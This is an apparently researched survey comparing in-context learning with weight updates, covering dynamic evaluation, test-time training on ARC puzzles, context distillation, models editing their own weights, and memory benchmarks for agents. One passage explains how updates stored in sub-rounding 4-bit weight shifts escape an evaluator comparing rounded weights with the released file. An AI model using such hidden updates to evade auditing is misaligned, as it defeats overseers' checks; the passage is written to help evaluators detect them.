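Researchers disagree about how far a model can do without lasting weight updates by holding everything it needs to know for a job in its context window. Part of the disagreement is about storage.

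Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure the benefit of new data by how many bits it saves the model in predicting the answers to new questions. For either method, the expected saving is:

bits stored about the answer + correction of the model's prior − decoding loss

The second term covers general adjustments, such as learning which kinds of answer to expect. The decoding loss is the stored information that the model fails to use. A context holds only the material that fits in its window, but it keeps all of it. Fine-tuning can draw on any amount of data, but it has to fit what it keeps into a fixed number of weights, which already hold what the model learned before.

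Chlon and Huang tested this with a small transformer trained on regression problems like those of Garg and colleagues, with a context window that held 8 or 16 examples. When the examples fitted in the window, in-context learning did better than fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per test question, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse. Once the window was full, the gain from context stopped growing, while the gain from fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 with 1,024, close to the maximum of 11.5 for any method. Fine-tuning overtook in-context learning at 128 examples for the window of 8 and at 256 for the window of 16.

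The case for long contexts is that windows keep growing, so more material fits, and reading it doesn't damage what the model already knows. Ghosh and colleagues note that in-context learning with many examples preserves general language ability that fine-tuning partly destroys. When Skianis and Likas fine-tuned the small Qwen model to translate words into French and then to add 7, its translation score fell to between 1% and 12%, depending on the type of fine-tuning. With the examples for both tasks in its context, the unedited model scored 84% on translation and 87% on addition. Facts in the context are also easier to use in new ways, as the reversal tests showed.

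Supporters of weight updates reply that a model may use a long context badly even when the material fits into the window. Lampinen and colleagues shortened their contexts for this reason. Chlon and Huang found that fine-tuning GPT-2 saved 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token more than in-context learning on Shakespeare passages that fitted into its window. A context also takes up memory while it is in use, and its effect ends with the session unless the harness saves it. Developers can also reduce the forgetting that fine-tuning causes. When Skianis and Likas included the translation examples in the second round of training, the translation score recovered to between 64% and 73%, still below the in-context score.

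The evidence on when fine-tuning outperforms context comes from models with far smaller windows than current ones, so it doesn't show when this would happen for a frontier model with a million-token window. The results favour context when the material fits in the window and matters for only a few questions. The case for weight updates is stronger when the material exceeds the window or many later sessions will need it.

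The two methods also work together. In Lampinen and colleagues' fix, the model worked out what the facts implied with those facts in context, and training then stored the results in the weights. Context distillation combines the methods similarly by training a model to answer without a prompt as it does with one.

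## Models whose weights change during the test

A model fine-tuned before a test answers every question with the same weights. Some methods instead update the weights during the test, for example by taking gradient steps on the document the model is reading or on the solved examples that come with a puzzle. The model's score then depends on what it has already processed and on when the software restores the original weights. Researchers call several of these methods test-time training, but some also use that name for models whose weights stay fixed.

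| Method | What changes | On what data | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic evaluation | Some or all of the weights | The text the model has just predicted | Usually at the start of each document |
| Linear attention | A running matrix; the weights stay fixed | The tokens in the context | With every new sequence |
| Context distillation | The weights, or a small adapter | The model's own answers when it has a prompt | Only if someone restores the old weights |
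| Test-time training on puzzles | A small adapter | The solved examples in the puzzle | After each puzzle |
| Self-rewriting | Weights that the model edits with code | Graded practice problems | At the start of each session, but a submitted edit stays |

### Score first, then update

Dynamic evaluation dates back to at least 2010. The software cuts a text into chunks and works through them in order:

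1. The model predicts each token of the chunk from the tokens before it, and the software records the loss.
2. The software takes a gradient step on that loss, which changes the weights.
3. The model predicts the next chunk with the new weights.
4. At the end of the document, the software restores the original weights.

For chunk c_t, the first two steps are:

loss_t = −log p(c_t | earlier text; w_t)

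w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇loss_t

Each chunk of text has to be scored before the model trains on it, because otherwise the model would be predicting text it had just seen. For example, a model that hasn't seen a string of random digits can't give the correct digit a probability above 1/10 on average, so its loss can't stay below ln 10, or 2.30 nats per digit. A model that took enough gradient steps on each chunk before predicting it could memorise the digits and bring the loss close to zero. If the model predicts first, each step can help only with later chunks, which earlier random digits don't help it predict.

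In *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019), Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues applied the method to Transformer-XL, an early transformer that could look back over long texts. Its perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles fell from 18.3 to 16.4. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per word, so a model that always splits its probability equally among 18 words, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 18. The 18.3 is the original model's published score. Krause and colleagues got 18.1 when they ran the model themselves, so the like-for-like improvement is about 9%. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) reports a similar fall, from 17.6 to 16.1, with a cruder version of the method.

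Older recurrent networks, the kind used in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017), had gained more than transformers from updating their weights during the test. On another Wikipedia dataset, the loss of one such network fell from 1.24 to 1.08 bits per character, compared with 0.99 to 0.94 for Transformer-XL. Krause and colleagues concluded that transformers already pick up some, but not all, of a text's recurring patterns from context.

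How often the weights reset also affects the result. In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (2024), Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues ran a model through 100 old books (11.8 million tokens) in a fixed order. With frozen weights, the loss was 2.26 nats per token. Continuous updating lowered it to 2.23, and updating with a reset at the start of each book lowered it to 2.20. The resets made the gain about one and a half times as large, based on the total losses, which are less rounded. Without resets, the model often did worse than the original at the start of a new book, because its weights had adapted to the previous ones. In that case, the score on the fiftieth book also depends on the 49 before it, so another tester would need the same books in the same order to reproduce it.

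Rannen-Triki and colleagues argue that dynamic evaluation blurs the distinction between in-context learning and fine-tuning, since both make predictions depend on tokens the model has already seen. An evaluator can still separate their effects by clearing the context or restoring the old weights. However, the average loss no longer measures a single set of weights. Processing a 32,000-token book in chunks of 128 tokens takes 250 gradient steps, so 250 slightly different sets of weights contribute to the score.

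### Three conditions for the same document

A lower loss after updating could mean that the weights now store information that a longer context would otherwise provide. Saka (2026) tested this in the preprint *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* by comparing three conditions. In the first two, the weights are frozen and the model sees either the full text or a short window of about 2,000 tokens. In the third, the model sees the same short window, but its weights change as it reads.

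Saka updated only one matrix in each feed-forward network, the one that produces its output, and only in the last quarter of the layers. After each chunk of 128 tokens, the software took one gradient step, and it reset the weights for every book. On 20 books of 32,000 tokens each, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B had these losses:

| Weights | Text in view | Loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Up to 32,000 tokens | 3.091 |
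| Frozen | Last 2,000 tokens | 3.093 |
| Updated | Last 2,000 tokens | 2.922 |

The longer context lowered the loss by 0.002, and the updates lowered it by 0.171, which reduced the perplexity from 22.0 to 18.6. This gain matches the one Saka reports elsewhere for a step size of 0.001. With the best step size, 0.01, the gain was 0.219 on 20 books, and the loss fell on all 98 long books in the test set. The updates changed the matrices by only about 0.2%, and reading the text with them took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

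The full context may have helped so little partly because the model is small. Average loss is also a poor measure of what a long context is for, since few words in a novel depend on a detail from 20,000 tokens earlier. Questions about such details test this directly, so Saka ran the same three conditions on benchmarks, with two larger models. In the third condition, the model read the whole document in chunks, updating its weights, and then answered with only the last 2,000 tokens in view. These are some of the results:

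| Benchmark | Model | Frozen, whole document, % | Frozen, short window, % | Updated, short window, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens (finding planted facts) | Qwen3-4B | 84 | 32 | 31 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 81 | 18 | 18 |
| BABILong (facts scattered through a long text) | Qwen3-4B | 39 | 11 | 12 |
| BABILong | Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 23 | 23 |
| SCOTUS (topic of a US Supreme Court case) | Qwen3.8-27B | 65 | 40 | 40 |

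Saka reports that the updates recovered none of the lost accuracy on eight benchmarks, but only six tested for recovery. The other two kept the passages in the prompt and tested whether training on them first would also help, which it didn't. Most of the tests had about 100 questions, too few to rule out a recovery of a point or two. On one benchmark, the updates seemed to recover 5 points in a first run with 60 questions, and 1.3 with 149 questions. But on the longer RULER test, the short window lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 63 points, and the updates recovered none of them.

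Saka's explanation is that the updates adapt the model to a document's style and vocabulary but don't let it retrieve particular facts. Suppose a novel mentions once that Captain Ferrars sleeps in cabin 17. Gradient steps on the novel make "Ferrars", nautical terms and old-fashioned phrases more probable throughout the book, which lowers the loss. To say which cabin is his, the model has to connect the captain with the number, and a few small steps on the late layers don't seem to create that connection. Attention can make the connection by looking up the sentence, but only while the sentence is in the context window.

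The timing of the gain fits this explanation. With the step size of 0.01, the loss was already lower in the first tenth of a book (2.98 compared with 3.11), when the model had taken at most 25 steps. Updating the first quarter of the layers instead of the last quarter raised the loss slightly, which suggests that the benefit comes from adjusting the model's output.

These results apply to models that were not trained to use such updates. According to Saka, two other methods, TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT, train the whole model to use its updates, with better retrieval reported after tens of billions of training tokens.

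### When the running state already adapts

The gain from gradient steps nearly disappeared in one kind of model. On the books, Qwen3-4B improved by 0.227 nats per token, or 8%, while Qwen3.5-4B improved by 0.012 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.019, both under 1%. The last two are hybrids, in which three out of four layers replace ordinary softmax attention with a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet. (The 27B model's benchmark results above are therefore weaker evidence about updates than those of Qwen3-4B, since the updates hardly changed its predictions in the first place.)

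A linear-attention layer stores what it has read in a running matrix S. In Gated DeltaNet, each new token, with key k and value v, changes the matrix by the delta rule. Leaving out the part that lets old content fade, the rule is:

S' = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here Sk is what the matrix currently returns for the key k, and v − Sk is its error. The strength β is a number that the layer computes for each token. The update is also a gradient descent step of size β on the loss ½‖v − Sk‖², because the gradient of that loss with respect to S is −(v − Sk)kᵀ.

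If S is a single number that starts at 0, β = 0.5, and the key 1 arrives three times with the value 2, then S becomes 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each step halves the difference between S and 2. The simple linear attention in the regression example would add 2 each time and reach 6.

So these layers already perform something like a gradient step at every token, and Saka argues that this leaves little for additional steps to improve. The comparison between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B supports this argument but doesn't settle it, because the models come from different releases and probably differ in more than their attention layers. Two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words and have no such running matrix, gained between 6% and 20%, as we would expect if the argument is right.

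For an evaluator, S is part of the state, like the key-value cache, because it starts afresh with every sequence and the forward pass computes it from the prompt using fixed weights. A normal run of the released model therefore includes it. S does resemble a weight, since it is a matrix that multiplies vectors and a learning rule updates it. Some researchers also use the name "test-time training" for layers of this type, so the name doesn't show whether a method changes the model's weights. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these layers can be rewritten as learned linear attention. To find out which kind of method a paper describes, it helps to check whether the software changes any number that would still affect a new, unrelated prompt.

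### Training on a statement or on its effects

Training on a fact repeatedly might store it in the weights even if training on it once doesn't. Saka trained Qwen3-4B on individual invented facts with the usual next-token loss. After one gradient step, the model correctly answered 3% of rephrased questions, the same as before training. After 20 passes over the fact, it correctly answered every question that used the training wording and 50% of rephrased questions. With the fact in its prompt, it correctly answered 83% of rephrased questions.

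The format of the question made a large difference. When Saka trained 100 facts into the 27B model's weights, the model answered 78% of rephrased questions in the plain question-and-answer layout used for training, but only 30% in the chat format. With the facts in the prompt instead, it answered 80% in the chat format, which suggests that the training had mostly taught it to continue text in the question-and-answer layout.

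Updating the weights with 30 facts also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.5% to 48.5%. About 24 of the 38 lost points came from answers without the marker that the grader looks for, and the other 14 came from wrong answers. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, so a tester who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

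Context distillation trains a model on the effects of a statement instead of its wording. The model first answers a set of questions with the statement s in its prompt. Training then changes the weights until the model gives the possible answers similar probabilities without s. In the notation used earlier, the aim is to bring A(w', empty) up to A(w, s), which is roughly the highest score one can expect when the model is its own teacher. Context distillation produces one set of weights for many questions, so it only approximates the effect of the prompt, unlike the exact patches that Goldwaser and colleagues computed anew for every token.

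Saka compared the two approaches on hidden rules about triples of whole numbers. The model had to judge which triples fit a rule, and the measure was again AUC, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Condition, Qwen3-8B | AUC |
|---|---|
| No rule in the prompt | 0.54 |
| Rule in the prompt | 0.84 |
| After context distillation, no rule in the prompt | 0.83 |
| After training on the text of the rule, no rule in the prompt | 0.50 |

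The last row comes from 30 games, compared with 100 for the others. After training on the text, the model could recite the rule perfectly but couldn't apply it. Distillation worked equally well on a hybrid model, which scored 0.88 both before and after the rule was removed from its prompt. Distillation barely affected Qwen3-8B's ability to follow a different rule in its prompt.

Saka reports that GSM8K scores also stayed almost the same after distillation. That comparison is less even, because it is between one distilled rule in an 8B model and 30 facts in a 4B model. The rules experiment is better evidence that the training objective matters, since it used the same rules for both objectives.

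Other methods can write many facts with less damage. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, stored 83–99% of a set of real facts in models from the Qwen3 and Gemma families, although one benchmark score fell by 13.7 points over six successive updates. Their method also shows that checking the model file is not always enough. The files stored each weight in 4 bits, rounded to one of 16 levels. If two adjacent levels are 0.10 and 0.20, a weight stored as 0.10 can move to 0.13 in the running model and still round to 0.10. The method stores the facts in these small shifts, which the operator keeps in a separate file. An evaluator who rounded the running weights again and compared them with the released file would find no difference, although the model's answers had changed. To detect such an update, the evaluator has to record the weights that the software runs, including any additions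 it loads.

### A temporary adapter for each puzzle

Saka also trained models on four demonstrations of a legal task, then removed the demonstrations from the prompt. Accuracy stayed at the zero-shot level. A method from 2024 gained much more from a few examples by training on them and also keeping them in the context.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid, and every cell must be correct.

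For each puzzle, the software built a small training set from the solved pairs. With three pairs A, B and C, it can make three practice puzzles:

```
A, B as examples: predict C
A, C as examples: predict B
B, C as examples: predict A
```

It then rotated and flipped the grids, swapped their colours and reordered the examples, which produced as many as 250 practice puzzles. A few gradient steps on these puzzles trained a LoRA adapter, while the original weights stayed frozen. The model then attempted the real puzzle using the adapter, with all the solved pairs in its context. Each puzzle got its own adapter. The answer to the test grid was never in the training set, so the score is as valid as one from dynamic evaluation in which the model predicts before it updates.

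The baseline had the same solved pairs in its context but no adapter. The comparison therefore measures what the weight change adds when the context stays the same:

A(w + adapter, s) − A(w, s)

A version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, which Akyürek and colleagues had first fine-tuned on other ARC-style puzzles, improved from 5% to 29% on 80 puzzles. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

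| Change to the method | Fewer puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No rotations, flips or colour swaps | 16 (55%) |
| Training on single pairs instead of practice puzzles | 11 (38%) |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 7 (24%) |

These percentages imply that the full method solved 29 of the 80 puzzles, or 36%, so the paper may have given some counts as percentages. Either way, accuracy rose about sixfold. The second row suggests that the adapter did more than store the three answers. Training on practice puzzles seems to have helped the model use the examples in its context.

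On the full public set of 400 puzzles, a model with eight billion weights improved from 18.3% to 47.1%. Some of this gain probably comes from voting, because the improved system also solved rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle and took a vote among the answers. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) gives separate figures for the two techniques on ARC's private test set. Voting over altered versions raised accuracy by a factor of 2.6, and fine-tuning during the test raised it by a further factor of three. A score that combines the two techniques therefore doesn't measure the effect of the weight updates alone.

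Akyürek and colleagues used another team's fine-tuned model and a program-writing system to reach 61.9% on the public set (62.8% in their results table), close to the human average of 60.2%. The same kind of combined system scored 47.5% on puzzles the organisers kept hidden. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles may differ more from the training material, and note that the models could have seen the public ones in training. Their table lists 82.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, so a high score did not require training on each puzzle.

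The method also worked on text. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, and the test provided ten solved examples for each. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% without examples, 50.5% with the examples in its context, and 57.8% when it also trained on them. Training on the examples one by one gave only 51.5%. The benefit varied by task, and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on one that involves evaluating logical expressions.

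Sharing one adapter across all tasks helped on BIG-Bench Hard but hurt on ARC. Some BIG-Bench Hard tasks are closely related, such as putting three objects in order and putting five in order. But with a shared adapter, the examples for one task influence the score on another, so the score is that of a model that received the examples for the whole benchmark in advance. A comparison with ordinary few-shot prompting, where each task has only its own examples, requires a separate adapter for each task.

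### A model that edits its own weights

The adapter on ARC is discarded after each puzzle. *Self-Adapting Language Models* describes a system called SEAL whose updates last. The model writes its own training data and instructions for an update, and ordinary fine-tuning then changes the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint from November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model change its own weights without gradients, by writing code. Frontier models edited a small Qwen model in much the same way in Skianis and Likas's experiments.

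The model was Qwen3.5-27B, one of the hybrids. In each session, it received a Python workspace, in which it could read and replace weights, and graded answers to practice mathematics problems. The workspace blocked gradients and training tools. The model could run an edited copy of itself, compare it with the original on practice problems and look at the activations of either. It had 20 such runs. The editing model's weights stayed the same throughout, so all the information it gathered about itself was in its context. At the end, it either withdrew its edit or submitted it, and a submitted edit remained after the session.

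Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it once on practice problems that the session couldn't access. Fan and colleagues then tested submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The original model scored 57.2%. In eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits:

| Session | Edit | Accuracy, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger time-step bias in 7 linear-attention layers | 57.8 | +0.5 |
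| 2 | Strong change along one direction in the last layer | 61.3 | +4.0 |
| 8 | Slightly larger time-step bias in all 48 linear-attention layers | 63.8 | +6.6 |

The first change could be due to chance, but the other two are very unlikely to be. The edited model had no additional prompt, so the 6.6-point gain came from the change in weights alone.

Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Accuracy rose because each of the three submitted edits replaced the one before and happened to score higher. In reverse order, the same edits would have produced a falling curve. Three different scores in random order have a one in six chance of rising throughout. The experiment shows that a session can produce a useful edit, but it doesn't test whether a model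 can keep improving by editing an already improved version of itself.

The best edit also seems to have reduced a fairly specific problem. The original model often failed to finish within its limit of 16,384 tokens, sometimes because it repeated the same sentence until it reached the limit. With the edit, the share of unfinished answers fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, a slightly larger change than the rise in accuracy. According to the model's explanation, the edit increases a time-step bias, which makes the running state in the linear-attention layers fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The edit improved results under this token limit, but that doesn't show that the model learned new mathematics, and the gain might be different with a higher limit.

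In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupted, located the matrix and limited its extreme values. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. With only the repairs to the damaged matrix, it would have solved 55.0%, so the model's other changes lowered the score.

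Fan and colleagues also claim that the ability emerges with scale. The 4B and 9B models made random changes that broke them, and the 2B model made no edit. But each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and the 27B model withdrew in five of its eight sessions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often a smaller model might succeed. All the models come from one family, and the sessions used only mathematics problems. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the outlet's automated newsroom, reported on 26 November that it had found no independent replication.

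## Agents that carry experience from one test task to the next

Few systems edit their own weights. Many agents meant to improve with use keep their weights frozen and carry experience forward in their context, notes or files, so only the state s changes between tasks. A score on a later task depends on what the agent did in the earlier ones. An evaluator can measure this effect by giving the same agent the same tasks twice, once letting its state build up (a stateful run) and once clearing the state before every task (a stateless run).

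### Forty questions about a disguised database

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) designed six tests for this comparison in *Continual Learning Bench*. (*CL-bench* is a different benchmark.) In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon office products, electronics and musical instruments, and their reviews. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question.

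The agent gets no description of the database, and the researchers have disguised the names of its tables and columns. Reviews of electronics are in a table called g2_reviews, where a column called vrf records whether the purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two groups. The researchers also included a column with an out-of-date average rating to mislead agents that don't look closely.

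To answer Question 8, an agent must count the verified purchases in the electronics data. An agent that has already worked out what g2_reviews and vrf mean needs one query, while an agent starting fresh would need two or three. A wrong answer scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1 − (queries used / 15), so a correct answer scores 0.93 with one query and 0.80 with three.

After question 20, the database changes, as it might when a company moves to a new system. The electronics products get a second price column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that worked before still runs but returns an outdated price. The dates of the musical-instrument reviews move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old entries disappear. An agent that relies on its earlier notes will get some answers wrong.

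### The gain over a stateless run

For each item t, Asawa and colleagues define the gain as

gain_t = stateful reward_t − stateless reward_t

This is the context gain A(w, s) − A(w, empty) from the first section, except that s grows with each item. Comparing the two runs on the same item cancels out the item's difficulty. A rising score within a single run is weaker evidence of learning, because the later items might be easier.

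To compare tests with different scales, they divide the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Here are two invented systems on a test with a maximum of 1:

| System | Stateless | Stateful | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.40 = 20% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.80 = 40% |

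System A has the higher score, but B learned more from the test. Someone choosing a system for a job of this length should still prefer A.

Something similar happened on the database test. With their full history in context, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 15.7 out of 40 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 15.0, but Opus gained 9.6 points from its experience and Flash gained 11.5. The difference between the gains is about as large as its standard error, so it could be chance. (The maximum of 40 is also out of reach, because nobody can count verified purchases without running a query.)

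A large gain can also come from a bad stateless run. On a test about patient survival, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest score of all twelve systems but the largest gain, because it had done even worse without its notes. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once because order can't matter when the state is cleared, but a second run could still score differently by chance. On a software test, GPT-5.4's stateless total was 8.1 with one memory system and 10.0 with another, although neither had any memories to use. The two systems may prompt the model differently, or the gap may be noise. The published margins of error reflect only the variation between stateful runs, so they are probably too narrow.

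### Results on six tests

Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each test, partly to check that earlier items would help with later ones. The last column below gives the normalised gain of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, calculated from the published totals:

| Test | Items | What the agent can learn | Normalised gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices in three shops | 71 |
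| Database questions | 40 | What the tables and columns mean | 25 |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | 24 |
| Software bugs | 19 | How two code repositories are organised | 23 |
| Patient survival | 20 | Risk factors shared by five differently coded studies | 7 |
| Poker | 120 | How each type of opponent plays | 3 |

The average of 25.4% was the highest of any system, and nearly half of it comes from the sales forecasts. Each year in that test, the agent receives the previous year's sales for only one shop, and older data is no longer available. The stateful agent can keep its earlier files, so much of its advantage may come from having more data to fit rather than from getting better at forecasting.

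Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest keeps the whole conversation in context. With a notepad, the model writes its own notes and sees them at the next step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after every item. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which condenses its history when it gets long. These are some of the averages over all six tests, with 95% margins and the price of one complete run:

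| Memory | Model | Normalised gain, % | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14 |

They conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The results for ACE and the notepad with these two models support this, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as plain context at the same cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full context (9.4% compared with 6.2%), though the margins of error overlap. It seems safer to say that no memory system clearly beat plain context. The tests are fairly short, and memory systems may be more useful when the history no longer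 fits in the context window.

Memory can make an agent perform worse. In the poker test, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 hands with no memory, but only 115 with the notepad. With its full history, it won 340.

These results date from June 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that updates its weights.

### How experience misleads an agent

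In the database test, agents often kept relying on wrong assumptions formed early on, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. One mistaken assumption about a column can cause errors on every later question that uses that column.

Some agents had the opposite problem and overreacted to the latest result. In the sales test, one agent scored 0.945 on its forecasts for all products and shops. It decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. When its next score was 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated sales of the same bed frame and predicted growth from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040. Neither score was bad, and a difference of 0.009 across 75 forecasts is very weak evidence about the sales of a single product.

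Agents can also fail to use information from earlier tasks. Each study in the survival test measures only some of the relevant variables, so the agent has to use earlier studies to estimate survival for many patient groups. At the fifteenth study, one agent decided that 28 of the 36 groups must belong to some other study and gave them all the same figures, although it had seen definitions of the missing variables in earlier studies. It received almost no credit for that item.

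To see where the gains came from, Asawa and colleagues separated the first item of each new stage, such as the first hand against a new type of opponent, from the items that followed. On a first item, an agent can rely only on what it learned in earlier stages. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full context both gained almost nothing on these items, so nearly all of their improvement came from repeated exposure to the same stage. A benchmark with fewer changes of stage would have made both look better.

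### The order of the tasks

If recent experience matters so much, the order of the tasks should affect the score. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times and shuffled the items within each stage where the test allowed it. This averages out some order effects, but the order of the stages stayed fixed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied order directly in *PATH-Bench*. They first worked out which tasks help or interfere with which others. For tasks i and j, they measured

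M_ij = score on j with i as a demonstration − score on j with no demonstration

They used three models to measure the context gain from one example for every ordered pair among 120 programming tasks, and again among 120 tasks that use software tools. They classified a pair as helpful, neutral or interfering if at least two models agreed on the direction of the effect.

They then gave agents long sequences of tasks in which one task, the probe, kept coming back:

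```
probe, 5 helpful tasks, probe, 6-12 tasks, probe, 6-12 tasks, probe, ...
```

After the five helpful tasks, each sequence had 100 more tasks. In some sequences 70% of these were helpful, and in others 70% were interfering. The agent could add to its memory only from the tasks between the probes, so it could not improve on the probe just by repeating it.

Suppose that an agent scores 40% on the first probe, 60% on the second, and then 50%, 70%, 40% and 50%. The last four average 52.5%. Forward transfer compares them with the first probe:

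52.5 − 40 = 12.5 points

Forgetting measures how far they fall below the second probe, counting any rise as zero:

(10 + 0 + 20 + 10) / 4 = 10 points

The agent is still better than when it started, but it has lost part of its gain from the five helpful tasks. Because rises don't cancel falls, random variation alone produces some measured forgetting. PATH-Bench reports the rises separately, so readers can check the net change.

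All eight agents used the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are three of them on the programming tasks. HippoRAG-v2 retrieves records of earlier tasks, AutoSkill turns experience into reusable skills, and AWM extracts general workflows:

| Agent | History | Average score, % | Forward transfer, points | Forgetting, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG-v2 | Mostly helpful | 70.5 | +4.6 | 5.3 |
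| HippoRAG-v2 | Mostly interfering | 67.9 | +7.0 | 16.2 |
| AutoSkill | Mostly helpful | 73.9 | +6.7 | 7.0 |
| AutoSkill | Mostly interfering | 71.0 | +6.7 | 7.9 |
| AWM | Mostly helpful | 65.6 | −4.7 | 8.5 |
| AWM | Mostly interfering | 62.0 | −8.4 | 12.5 |

Without memory, the model averaged 70.2% on the mostly helpful sequences and 67.7% on the others, so AWM's memory lowered the model's score on both. The two baselines show that the sequences differ in difficulty, so the rows for different histories are not strictly comparable.

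In the mostly interfering sequences, HippoRAG-v2 had slightly higher forward transfer than AutoSkill but about twice as much forgetting. The published figures imply that the five helpful tasks raised its probe score by about 17 points and that it later lost about 10 of them. An evaluator who tested it only at the beginning and end would have seen only a gain of about 7 points.

The agents' ranking also depended on the kind of task. AutoSkill had the best average on programming but scored slightly below the memory-free model on tool use. Clin, which stores general rules about cause and effect, scored below the memory-free model on programming but led on tool use, with 46.3% to the memory-free model's 42.8%. Helpful and interfering histories made much less difference on tool use. All the agents used the same model, so the rankings may differ with another.

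A smaller experiment compared task histories more fairly because it used the same probe for all of them. Each agent took the probe before the first task, after five tasks, and after ten. Five helpful tasks raised the probe score of all eight agents. Five interfering tasks lowered it for four agents, by up to 14.7 points, and raised it for the other four. The most recent tasks mattered more than all the earlier ones. When helpful tasks followed interfering ones, seven of the eight agents recovered. In the reverse order, five of the eight lost some of their earlier gain.

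In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two different orders. Clin had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other, where AWM rose from second to first. They used only three random seeds per order, so chance may explain some of these changes. Still, a ranking from one order is weak evidence about which agent learns best in general. As with the order of demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, adding more tasks to a single sequence doesn't solve this. Evaluators should test several orders and report how much the scores vary between them.

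Filtering the retrieved memories reduced forgetting for all three agents tested with it, on both kinds of task. Before each task, the model was called an extra time to choose whether to use the memories unchanged, summarise them or leave them out. But AutoSkill's average score on programming fell by 2.2 and 3.3 points for the two kinds of history, so filtering can remove useful experience too.

### A model's own errors in its context

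An agent's history contains its own answers as well as the tasks, and some of those answers are wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these errors in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigns each word, all of them common, a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The prompt contained everything the model needed, including the method.

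Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If a model's errors are independent and its accuracy per turn is a constant p, its chance of completing t turns without a mistake is p^t. At 99% accuracy, that would be 86% after 15 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore doesn't come from counting the same mistake repeatedly.

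There are two likely causes, the growing length of the context and the errors in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a history free of errors, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, which they attribute to length. It fell further as the share of errors increased. In the report's notation, the effect of the errors is

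A(w, history with errors) − A(w, correct history)

with the same weights, the same turn and a history in the same format. They call this self-conditioning.

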